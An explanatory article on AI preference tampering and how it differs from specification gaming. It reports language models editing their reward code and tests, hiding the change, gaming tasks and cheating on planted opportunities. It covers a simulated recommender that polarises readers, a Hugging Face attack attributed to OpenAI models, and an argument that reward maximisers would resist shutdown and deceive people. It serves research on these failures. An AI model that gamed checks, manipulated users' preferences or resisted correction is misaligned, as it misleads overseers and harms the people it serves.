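# Preference manipulation by AI systems and how it differs from specification gaming

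## Gaming a reward and changing the person behind it

Developers train many AI systems by giving their behavior a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting the systems to raise it. The reward stands in for a goal that is harder to write down, such as a clean house or a well-informed reader, and a system can often raise the reward without achieving the goal. One way is to exploit a flaw in the reward, which researchers call specification gaming, reward hacking or reward gaming. If the reward depends on what people like, choose or click, the system can also raise it by changing the people. Preference tampering means changing the preferences on which a system's reward depends because doing so raises the reward. It is preference manipulation if the means are illegitimate, such as deceit, hidden pressure or the exploitation of a weakness.

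There are many examples of specification gaming, often on video. There is less evidence of preference tampering, and it comes mostly from simulations. A claim about preference tampering can mean that a system would earn more reward by changing people, that a trained system has learned to do so, or that real people have changed as a result, and each needs its own evidence.

### Agents, rewards and the Markov decision process

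In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) counts corporations and thermostats as agents. Reinforcement learning trains an agent using rewards. At each step, the agent is in some state, which is everything about the current situation that matters for what comes next. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for a policy with the highest possible average total reward.

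The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

When the discount factor γ is close to 1, a reward many steps away counts almost as much as one now. When γ is 0, only the present reward counts, and the system is myopic. A system's horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. Horizon matters a great deal once people are part of the environment, because changing someone usually means giving up some reward now for more later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender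 Systems* that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) spell out the assumptions of an MDP in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Time comes in steps, the agent chooses its actions freely, and the next state depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" part), by rules that stay the same over time. They regard these assumptions as fairly mild, but they question the further assumption that a designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task.

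### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its leading example is a robot arm that flipped over a Lego brick.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks, since random movement almost never produces one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for the completed stack. In one version, they measured the lift from the wrong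 point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, so the arm turned the brick over and received the reward without stacking it.

Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, in a list of reward-design mishaps. The list also includes an arm that never stacked the brick, because stacking would have ended the rewards for grasping before the larger reward came. Both are ordinary engineering errors. For the flip, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov's team eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. A better reward can fix such errors because nothing the arm does to a brick changes what the designers want done with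 it.

Language models game their tasks too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, each with a loophole, and every leading model they tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. One of their settings comes close to preference tampering. A model acting as a customer service agent is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and it games the task if it leaves out the link more often for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one. This raises the average rating by changing which customers can give one, without improving any customer's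 opinion of the service.

Later models still have this problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents assignments that each contained a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent must work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, but the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Because the opportunities were planted, these rates do not estimate how often the same agents cheat in ordinary use, but they leave little doubt that capable systems learn policies of this kind.

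### True and proxy rewards

A definition that mentions what the designer intended is hard to use in a proof. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the intention with a second reward function. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the agent trains on. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

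J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable and the agent can optimise it safely.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's measure. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these at 1 and 2.

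For the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so its values under the proxy and the true reward are both linear functions of the same visit counts. If two non-constant linear functions never rank neighbouring points in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

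Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy's only flaw is that it fails to reward some exceptionally good behaviour. A dishwashing robot's proxy could be hackable because it doesn't reward solving climate change, though that omission is no cause for concern. A proxy can also be hackable without ever being hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) sets a more practical threshold. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and true reward are correlated, and says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the base policy is typical human driving. A controller optimised for the proxy hacks its reward if total commuting time is longer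 than it was with human drivers.

Both definitions take the true reward as given and fixed while the agent acts. They concern only how far the proxy departs from it.

### When the agent can reach the specification

That fixity is an assumption, and Krakovna and colleagues name it: designers commonly suppose that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. The supposition holds in a sealed simulator. It fails in the world, where every specification has a physical form, whether a reward function stored on a computer or preferences in somebody's head. An agent that can act on that physical form can engage in reward tampering, of which preference tampering is one variety and rewriting the reward program another. (Researchers differ over whether to count tampering as a kind of reward hacking.)

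The post gives the example of a hypothetical system for optimising traffic. The system can satisfy its users by giving useful directions. It can also influence them to have preferences that are easier to satisfy, by "nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach". A driver who used to spend Saturdays at the coast might, after a year of suggestions, prefer the retail park off the motorway. She arrives on time and is content with the service. Both methods earn the system a high reward, and according to the post, there is no clear distinction between them. Unlike the Lego brick example, this one doesn't require a faulty measurement. The system can record her satisfaction with perfect accuracy and still gain from having changed what satisfies her.

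Russell made the same kind of argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* about the algorithms that already select items for social media feeds, typically to maximise the chance of a click. He argued that such an algorithm gets more clicks by making users more predictable than by only learning what they like, because it can show predictable users items they are likely to click. He said that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so the algorithm would move users towards extremes even though nobody had given it a political purpose.

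It is less clear how much of this has happened. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and relied on common sense for the link between extremity and predictability. He added that the platforms' secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments that could test the claim. There is also reason to doubt it, because shifting a person's taste is slow and uncertain, and may bring few clicks compared with matching the taste the person already has. Extreme material also draws clicks immediately, so a recommender that optimises only for immediate clicks might promote it anyway, and users might drift as a side effect. A polarised audience would therefore not prove that the system had learned to polarise it. The argument strongly supports the existence of an incentive, but gives much weaker support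 to claims about what platforms had done by 2019.

### Thirty recommendations

In an invented example, a recommender will show one reader 30 articles and earns a reward of 1 for each click. She likes cookery and clicks a cookery article with probability 0.3, so 30 of them bring 9 expected clicks. She clicks articles with misleading headlines with probability 0.5, so 30 of those bring 15 expected clicks, but each one she opens annoys her.

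At first, she clicks on articles written to provoke outrage with probability 0.1. Suppose that after seeing five of them she acquires a taste for them and clicks on later ones with probability 0.7. Thirty outrage articles then bring an expected 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 clicks from the first five and 25 × 0.7 = 17.5 from the rest, for a total of 18. If we model this as an MDP whose state is the number of outrage articles she has seen, the best policy over 30 steps is to show outrage articles from the first step.

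A myopic recommender would never cause the shift, because at every step 0.1 is less than 0.5. The shift also wouldn't be worthwhile over a short run, because outrage overtakes misleading headlines only from the sixteenth recommendation onwards.

Now the developers notice the misleading headlines and repair the score so that it rewards only satisfied reading, meaning that she finishes the article and afterwards considers it worth her time. Misleading headlines drop from 15 to 0. Cookery stays at 9, assuming every recipe she opens pleases her. Outrage stays at 18, since she now wants it and enjoys what she gets. The repair even helps outrage, because its nearest competitor is now cookery. Changing the reader becomes worthwhile from the eighth recommendation instead of the sixteenth.

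Calling the outrage policy reward hacking requires a true reward, which could be based on either her original taste or her final one. Under her original taste, 30 outrage articles are worth 3 satisfied readings, well below cookery's 9, but under her final taste she would choose outrage. The definition from Skalse and colleagues can be applied only after someone decides which taste to use.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

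A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, events and rewards that shows how an action can affect reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a very similar recommender. A square stands for the agent's decision (which posts to show), a diamond for its reward (clicks), and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions when it chooses posts. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's later opinions.

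An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. The user's later opinions meet this condition, because the posts influence them and they influence her clicks. Her original opinions also influence her clicks, but they don't meet the condition because no arrow runs to them from the posts. An incentive to control a person's preferences or beliefs is called an influence incentive. If the posts also spoiled the user's sleep, but sleep had no effect on clicks, the lost sleep would only be a side effect, because the recommender would gain nothing by causing it.

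The rule relies on a counterfactual, and the invented reader illustrates it. If she sees 30 outrage articles but her taste stays where it would have been had she seen only cookery, she clicks 30 × 0.1 = 3 times. If her taste responds to the articles, she clicks 18 times, so 15 of the 18 clicks come from the change in her taste. With misleading headlines, she clicks 15 times whether her taste is held fixed or allowed to respond, so their entire gain comes from the posts' direct effect on her clicks.

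Cutting only the path is therefore enough to remove the influence incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of her actual clicks. Her later opinions then don't affect the reward. In the invented case, this lowers outrage to 3 and puts misleading headlines back on top, because she would have clicked those from the start.

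| What the recommender shows | Reward for clicks | Reward for satisfied reading | Reward for clicks predicted from her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cookery articles | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 misleading headlines | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30 outrage articles | 18 | 18 | 3 |

An arrow in a causal diagram means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. A diagram's accuracy also depends on how well the person who drew it understood the causal relationships, and it doesn't show the size of any effect. Two recommenders can have the same diagram even if changing a reader's taste gains one of them fifteen clicks and the other a hundredth of a click.

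## A gridworld agent that can rewrite its own reward

A gridworld is a small simulated board on which an agent moves one tile at a time. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use one that contains rocks, diamonds, a goal area and a user. The agent pushes an object by walking into it, and its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to the goal area. In the plain version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. In the version with tampering, the weights on diamonds and rocks can change:

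Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Each Θ is a reward parameter, equal to +1 or −1, with its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter changes sign. When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1, as the designer intends. The two values start reversed, so at first the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

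The implemented reward function is the formula with the parameters' current values, and it produces the reward the agent receives. The intended reward function is the formula with diamonds always at +1 and rocks always at −1. The designer expects the implemented function to come to match the intended one, provided that the agent doesn't walk around the user and stays off the parameter tiles. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by breaking conditions like these. An MDP by itself doesn't distinguish a parameter tile from any other tile, so someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function.

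A standard reinforcement learning agent does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting every rock and diamond. From the starting values, it needs to step once onto the diamond parameter's tile and then avoid the user, who would set the rock parameter back to −1. If one diamond and two rocks are in the goal area, the agent receives 1 + 2 = 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

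*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to more capable agents. If tampering increases reward at every later step, a capable reward maximiser also benefits from preventing people from switching it off or undoing the change, and from deceiving them until it is able to prevent this. The argument is about an ideal maximiser with a very long horizon, and a trained system may behave quite differently.

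### Code, feedback and inputs

An agent can tamper with a reward function directly by changing the program that computes the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the feedback that trains or corrects the reward function, for example by walking around the user, which prevents a correction. Everitt and colleagues treat both as reward function tampering.

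Input tampering falsifies what the reward function receives without changing the function itself. In a second gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. The most rewarding policy is to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area. The function still counts correctly, but the diamonds it counts are fake. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent according to its own beliefs about where the diamonds are, since it needs accurate beliefs to plan. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

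The same distinction applies when a person supplies the reward. A chatbot that convinces a programmer that her broken code works has falsified the input to her reward function. If it instead lowers her standards until broken code satisfies her, it has changed the function, which is preference tampering.

Everitt and colleagues are not quite consistent about how tampering relates to gaming. They exclude gaming from reward tampering but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". The statements are compatible if the exclusion covers only gaming that leaves the reward process untouched. For example, the arm that flipped a Lego brick reached a position that the reward function overvalued, without altering the function or its measurements. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a robotic gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be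 grasping the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) lists this as reward hacking, but one could also call it tampering with the observer's view.

### Protecting the reward or ignoring changes to it

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He had the agent evaluate the future with the reward function it has when it chooses. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ the reward parameters at step t. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Setting both parameters to +1 gains this agent nothing directly, because it still scores the future with the old values.

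If the parameters do change, however, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates such reversals when planning has a reason to prevent them, since gathering diamonds later would score badly under its current reward function. In the gridworld, this agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, so it never inflates its reward but also blocks a correction it badly needs.

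The agent can instead plan as though its present reward function will govern all its future actions. It then has no reason to prevent or cause a change to that function. It walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent gathers diamonds. Whether the correction happens depends partly on the layout, because an agent that is indifferent to correction won't make a detour to get it. Everitt and colleagues prefer this design when the user needs to be able to change the reward, and the protective one when accidental changes are the greater danger.

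These results rest on assumptions about the implemented reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, the agent may change it to influence others, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the protective agent may alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores future changes doesn't need this assumption.
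- It is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not its own later settings. If it gave points for a parameter being +1 tomorrow, the agent could earn them by switching the parameter.

A reader's taste isn't private in this sense, because it affects what she does next, which is one reason these designs fail for recommenders.

A shorter horizon can also remove the incentive, as with the myopic recommender, because switching a parameter while the goal area is empty earns nothing at that step. *MONA* (2025) proves a general version of this for a method that trains an agent on each step's reward plus an overseer's approval of that step. The agent has an incentive to control the immediate state and reward but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all.

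### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent can also treat the user's corrections as evidence about a reward function it doesn't yet know, but it then risks steering that evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child can predict that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

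If the parents always agree, asking either of them simply reveals a fact. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, which means that there is a way of assigning reward functions to possible worlds such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible world. The agent's experience changes only its estimate of which world it is in, and the world determines the reward function.

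A process can also be open to manipulation even if it is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the expected reward function in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The process is still unriggable because each colour's reward function keeps a probability of one half. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

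Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a gridworld where each move costs 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, it gives each career half weight, so it went straight to the money for a nominal reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable version of the same process earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict. This detour lowers the reward under either career, and the agent finished with 9.5 instead of 9.9.

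Everitt and colleagues describe two uninfluenceable designs. One is a direct-learning agent, which tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, if the agent has reason to trust the correction, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how far to trust the user. The designer has to specify this, and a mistake may lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

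A counterfactual agent maximises the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what they would have written. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

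Either design may lead an agent to seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to make many decisions in advance.

With one diamond and two rocks, the agents finish with these rewards per step:

| Agent | Objects in the goal area | Reward by the agent's own measure | Intended reward |
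|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Protects its current reward | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores future reward changes | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

### A user who never changes

The last column is meaningful because the agent can't change the intended reward. Diamonds are worth +1 to the designer throughout, and the user makes the same correction at every visit. Everitt and colleagues state that they consider only a fixed task. The direct-learning agent can't tamper with the intended reward because they model that reward as outside the agent's influence.

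A person's preferences have no such protection. Suppose the agent could talk to the user, and after enough conversation she came to like rocks. She would then sincerely set both parameters to +1. The agent would receive a reward of 3 per step without avoiding her or touching a parameter tile, and the implemented reward would match her wishes exactly. A direct-learning agent that served whatever she currently wanted would have an incentive to start the conversation. A counterfactual agent would serve the preferences she would have had without the conversation.

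### Language models that edit their own tests

The gridworld results describe what an optimal agent would do. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) provided the first evidence that a language model could come to tamper with its reward after learning milder forms of gaming. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The earliest involved sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by echoing their political views. In a later one, the model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to a version of its own code, including its reward, a setting in which it had never been trained.

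The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials. Training away the sycophancy substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training made no significant difference. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the result as a weak positive signal because of these conditions and the low rates. The experiment measured edits to code, not any effect of the flattery on users.

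Tampering is much more common when it is easy and training rewards it. Africa and Ting trained two small open models to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external measure as the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, and by 0.92 when they did. A shorter horizon wouldn't help, because Africa and Ting prove that if a perfect grade is always available and honest work earns less reward, inflating the grade is optimal for every discount factor below 1, including 0.

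Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that tested the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, with 3 billion parameters, cheated about 60 percent of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat only after first imitating about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. It then cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles by making the test approve any answer. Changing the target resembles preference tampering, because the model makes the goal easier instead of reaching it. The researchers could detect this because they had kept the original target.

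Leading models also tamper without special training by experimenters. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 modifying tests and scoring code. METR, which evaluates advanced models, found reward hacking of any kind in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, possibly because o3 could see the whole scoring function. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one reward-hacking plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. o3 received no reward for these scores, so METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what the model had learned in training. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit specific features of a task substantially reduced gaming.

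*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts tampering with the evaluation separately from gaming a weak metric. Across 13 models, the overall exploit rate ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent, and tampering was among the main exploits for four of the five models that cheated most often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but had different later training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. Restricting file access and checking work more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with no significant loss of performance. Developers can't protect a user's preferences in the same way, because the system has to interact with the user to do its job.

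Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clearer evidence that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

None of this shows that a model is pursuing reward as the gridworld agent does, because it could be cheating out of a narrow habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer that prefers the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour follows the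 grader's preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is. In versions of o3 from before its safety training, reward-seeking increased over the course of reinforcement learning. In a late version, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded heavily influenced even whether it kept a promise not to use a restricted tool. The graders in the documents were fictional programs, and the study didn't test whether a model would try to change what a grader prefers.

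## A simulated news recommender that polarises its readers

A news recommender influences its readers by choosing what they read. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021, revised 2023) examined when reinforcement learning gives a recommender an incentive to use that influence, and then trained one that used it on simulated readers. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions, preferences or beliefs as part of a policy for increasing long-term engagement.

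### The route through a reader's interests

An MDP of news recommendation can easily leave out the reader. Its state records how recent recommendations performed, such as the number of clicks on each topic in the past hour or day, and its actions are the articles the system could show next.

Evans and Kasirzadeh use two students to explain what this misses. Alice and Bob have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on the next article, which is about federal politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden variable, θ, to the causal influence diagram. θ represents the user's preferences, opinions and interests at each step, which the recommender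 never observes.

As in the recommender diagram from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a recommendation can now earn reward directly or by changing the reader's interests in ways that make her more likely to click on later articles. The designer can't remove the second route by deleting the click history from the state, because the recommender needs that history to plan ahead, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning. Rewarding reading time as well as clicks doesn't remove it either.

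### Learnable and exploited tampering

User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at one or more steps. This requires that its recommendations can affect its reward through θ, and that some change in θ would raise the expected reward. Learnable tampering is thus an influence incentive, which a particular system might not learn to act on.

Let π be the policy that training produced, and π′ the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's preferences, θ. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if π(s) ≠ π′(s) for at least one state s.

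This counterfactual test distinguishes learning about a reader from changing her. A recommender that shows a new reader a mixture of articles to discover her tastes would do so whether or not those tastes could change. But it would show her an article she will probably ignore, in order to make her keener on other articles, only if her tastes could change.

Taken literally, the definition covers too much. A recommender might stop showing gruesome photographs because they put readers off the news for weeks. It would count as exploiting user tampering because its policy differs from π′, even though it avoids changing its readers. The policies from two training runs can also differ in some state by chance, so a fair test would have to compare many runs from each world.

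### Five readers and three sources

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source and receives a reward of 1 if she clicks. Its state consists of the number of articles shown and the number clicked for each source. The discount factor is 0.999.

Each reader has three click probabilities, one per source, and the source with the highest initial probability determines whether she counts as left-wing, centrist or right-wing. When a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. Right-wing readers respond to left-wing articles in the same way. The increase happens whether or not the reader clicks, and her other two probabilities stay the same. Evans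 and Kasirzadeh capped the probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for a reader to click on everything from her own side. (Their formal statement of the rule has a cap of 1 instead.)

Polarising a reader loses clicks at first but can gain more later. The strong left-wing reader clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1, so showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks immediately. It also raises her probability of clicking on a left-wing article to 0.4 × 1.055 = 0.422, a gain of 0.022 expected clicks for every left-wing article she sees afterwards. After fourteen such articles, the total gain of 14 × 0.022 = 0.308 outweighs the loss.

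If the recommender shows her k right-wing articles and then only left-wing ones, the expected number of clicks is

0.1k + (30 − k) × 0.4 × 1.055ᵏ

for as long as her click probability remains below the cap. With k = 0, this comes to 12 clicks. With k = 5, it is 13.6, and with k = 11 it reaches its maximum of 14.8, by which point her left-wing probability is 0.72. A twelfth right-wing article takes her to the cap, and the total falls to 14.7. The choice of cap hardly matters, because with a cap of 1 the best plan would bring 14.9.

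The table gives the same calculation for all five readers, using the average factor and assuming that the recommender already knows each reader's type.

| Reader | Click probabilities (left, centre, right) | Clicks from 30 articles of her favourite kind | Opposing articles in the best polarising plan | Clicks from that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 12 | 11 | 14.8 |
| Moderate left | 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 | 9 | 14 | 11.6 |
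| Centrist | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 12 | none | – |
| Moderate right | 0.1, 0.25, 0.3 | 9 | 14 | 11.6 |
| Strong right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 12 | 11 | 14.8 |

The recommender starts each run without knowing which reader it has. If it spends seven steps finding out, 23 remain. In those steps, showing the strong left-wing reader only left-wing articles would get 9.2 clicks, and starting with seven or eight right-wing ones would get 10.0. The advantage of polarising her shrinks from 2.8 clicks to 0.8.

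### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates as rewards arrive. Industrial systems of this type use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the simpler version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a deep version might settle on a harmless policy even if a more rewarding harmful one existed. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which isn't true when the reader's interests are hidden. However, they retrained the agent several times and it arrived at much the same policy each time, which is better evidence of convergence than the proof.

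They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each reader. With the left-wing readers, it spent about the first quarter of each run on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's tastes. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate. In the remaining half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the reader was now more likely to click on. The middle phase was close in length to the seven or eight articles in the calculation above.

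With right-wing readers, the recommender did the reverse. No article changes the centrist's click probabilities, and the recommender showed her the three sources roughly in proportion to her initial preferences, so it hadn't simply learned to polarise everybody. The same three phases appeared with four readers who weren't in the training data, including an extremely left-wing one with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

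Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that the policy exploits user tampering, but they don't report running their own counterfactual test, which would have required training a second recommender with the polarisation rule switched off. Their conclusion is still plausible because, without the rule, showing a right-wing article to a reader already identified as left-wing earns less reward and brings no later benefit. But without the comparison, we can't tell how many of the right-wing recommendations were due to user tampering and how many to continued testing or imperfect learning.

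Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the recommender with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to whichever has the best click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a less harmful one did about as well. But it also suggests that the incentive to polarise was weak, and that a small penalty or a slightly shorter run might have removed it.

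The random baseline also polarises its readers, though by accident. Ten random choices raise the strong left-wing reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to about 0.48 on average. A platform that measured only its readers' final tastes would find a shift under both recommenders. It would need to examine the policies to find out that only one had been trained to pick articles for that effect.

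### The reward function stays the same

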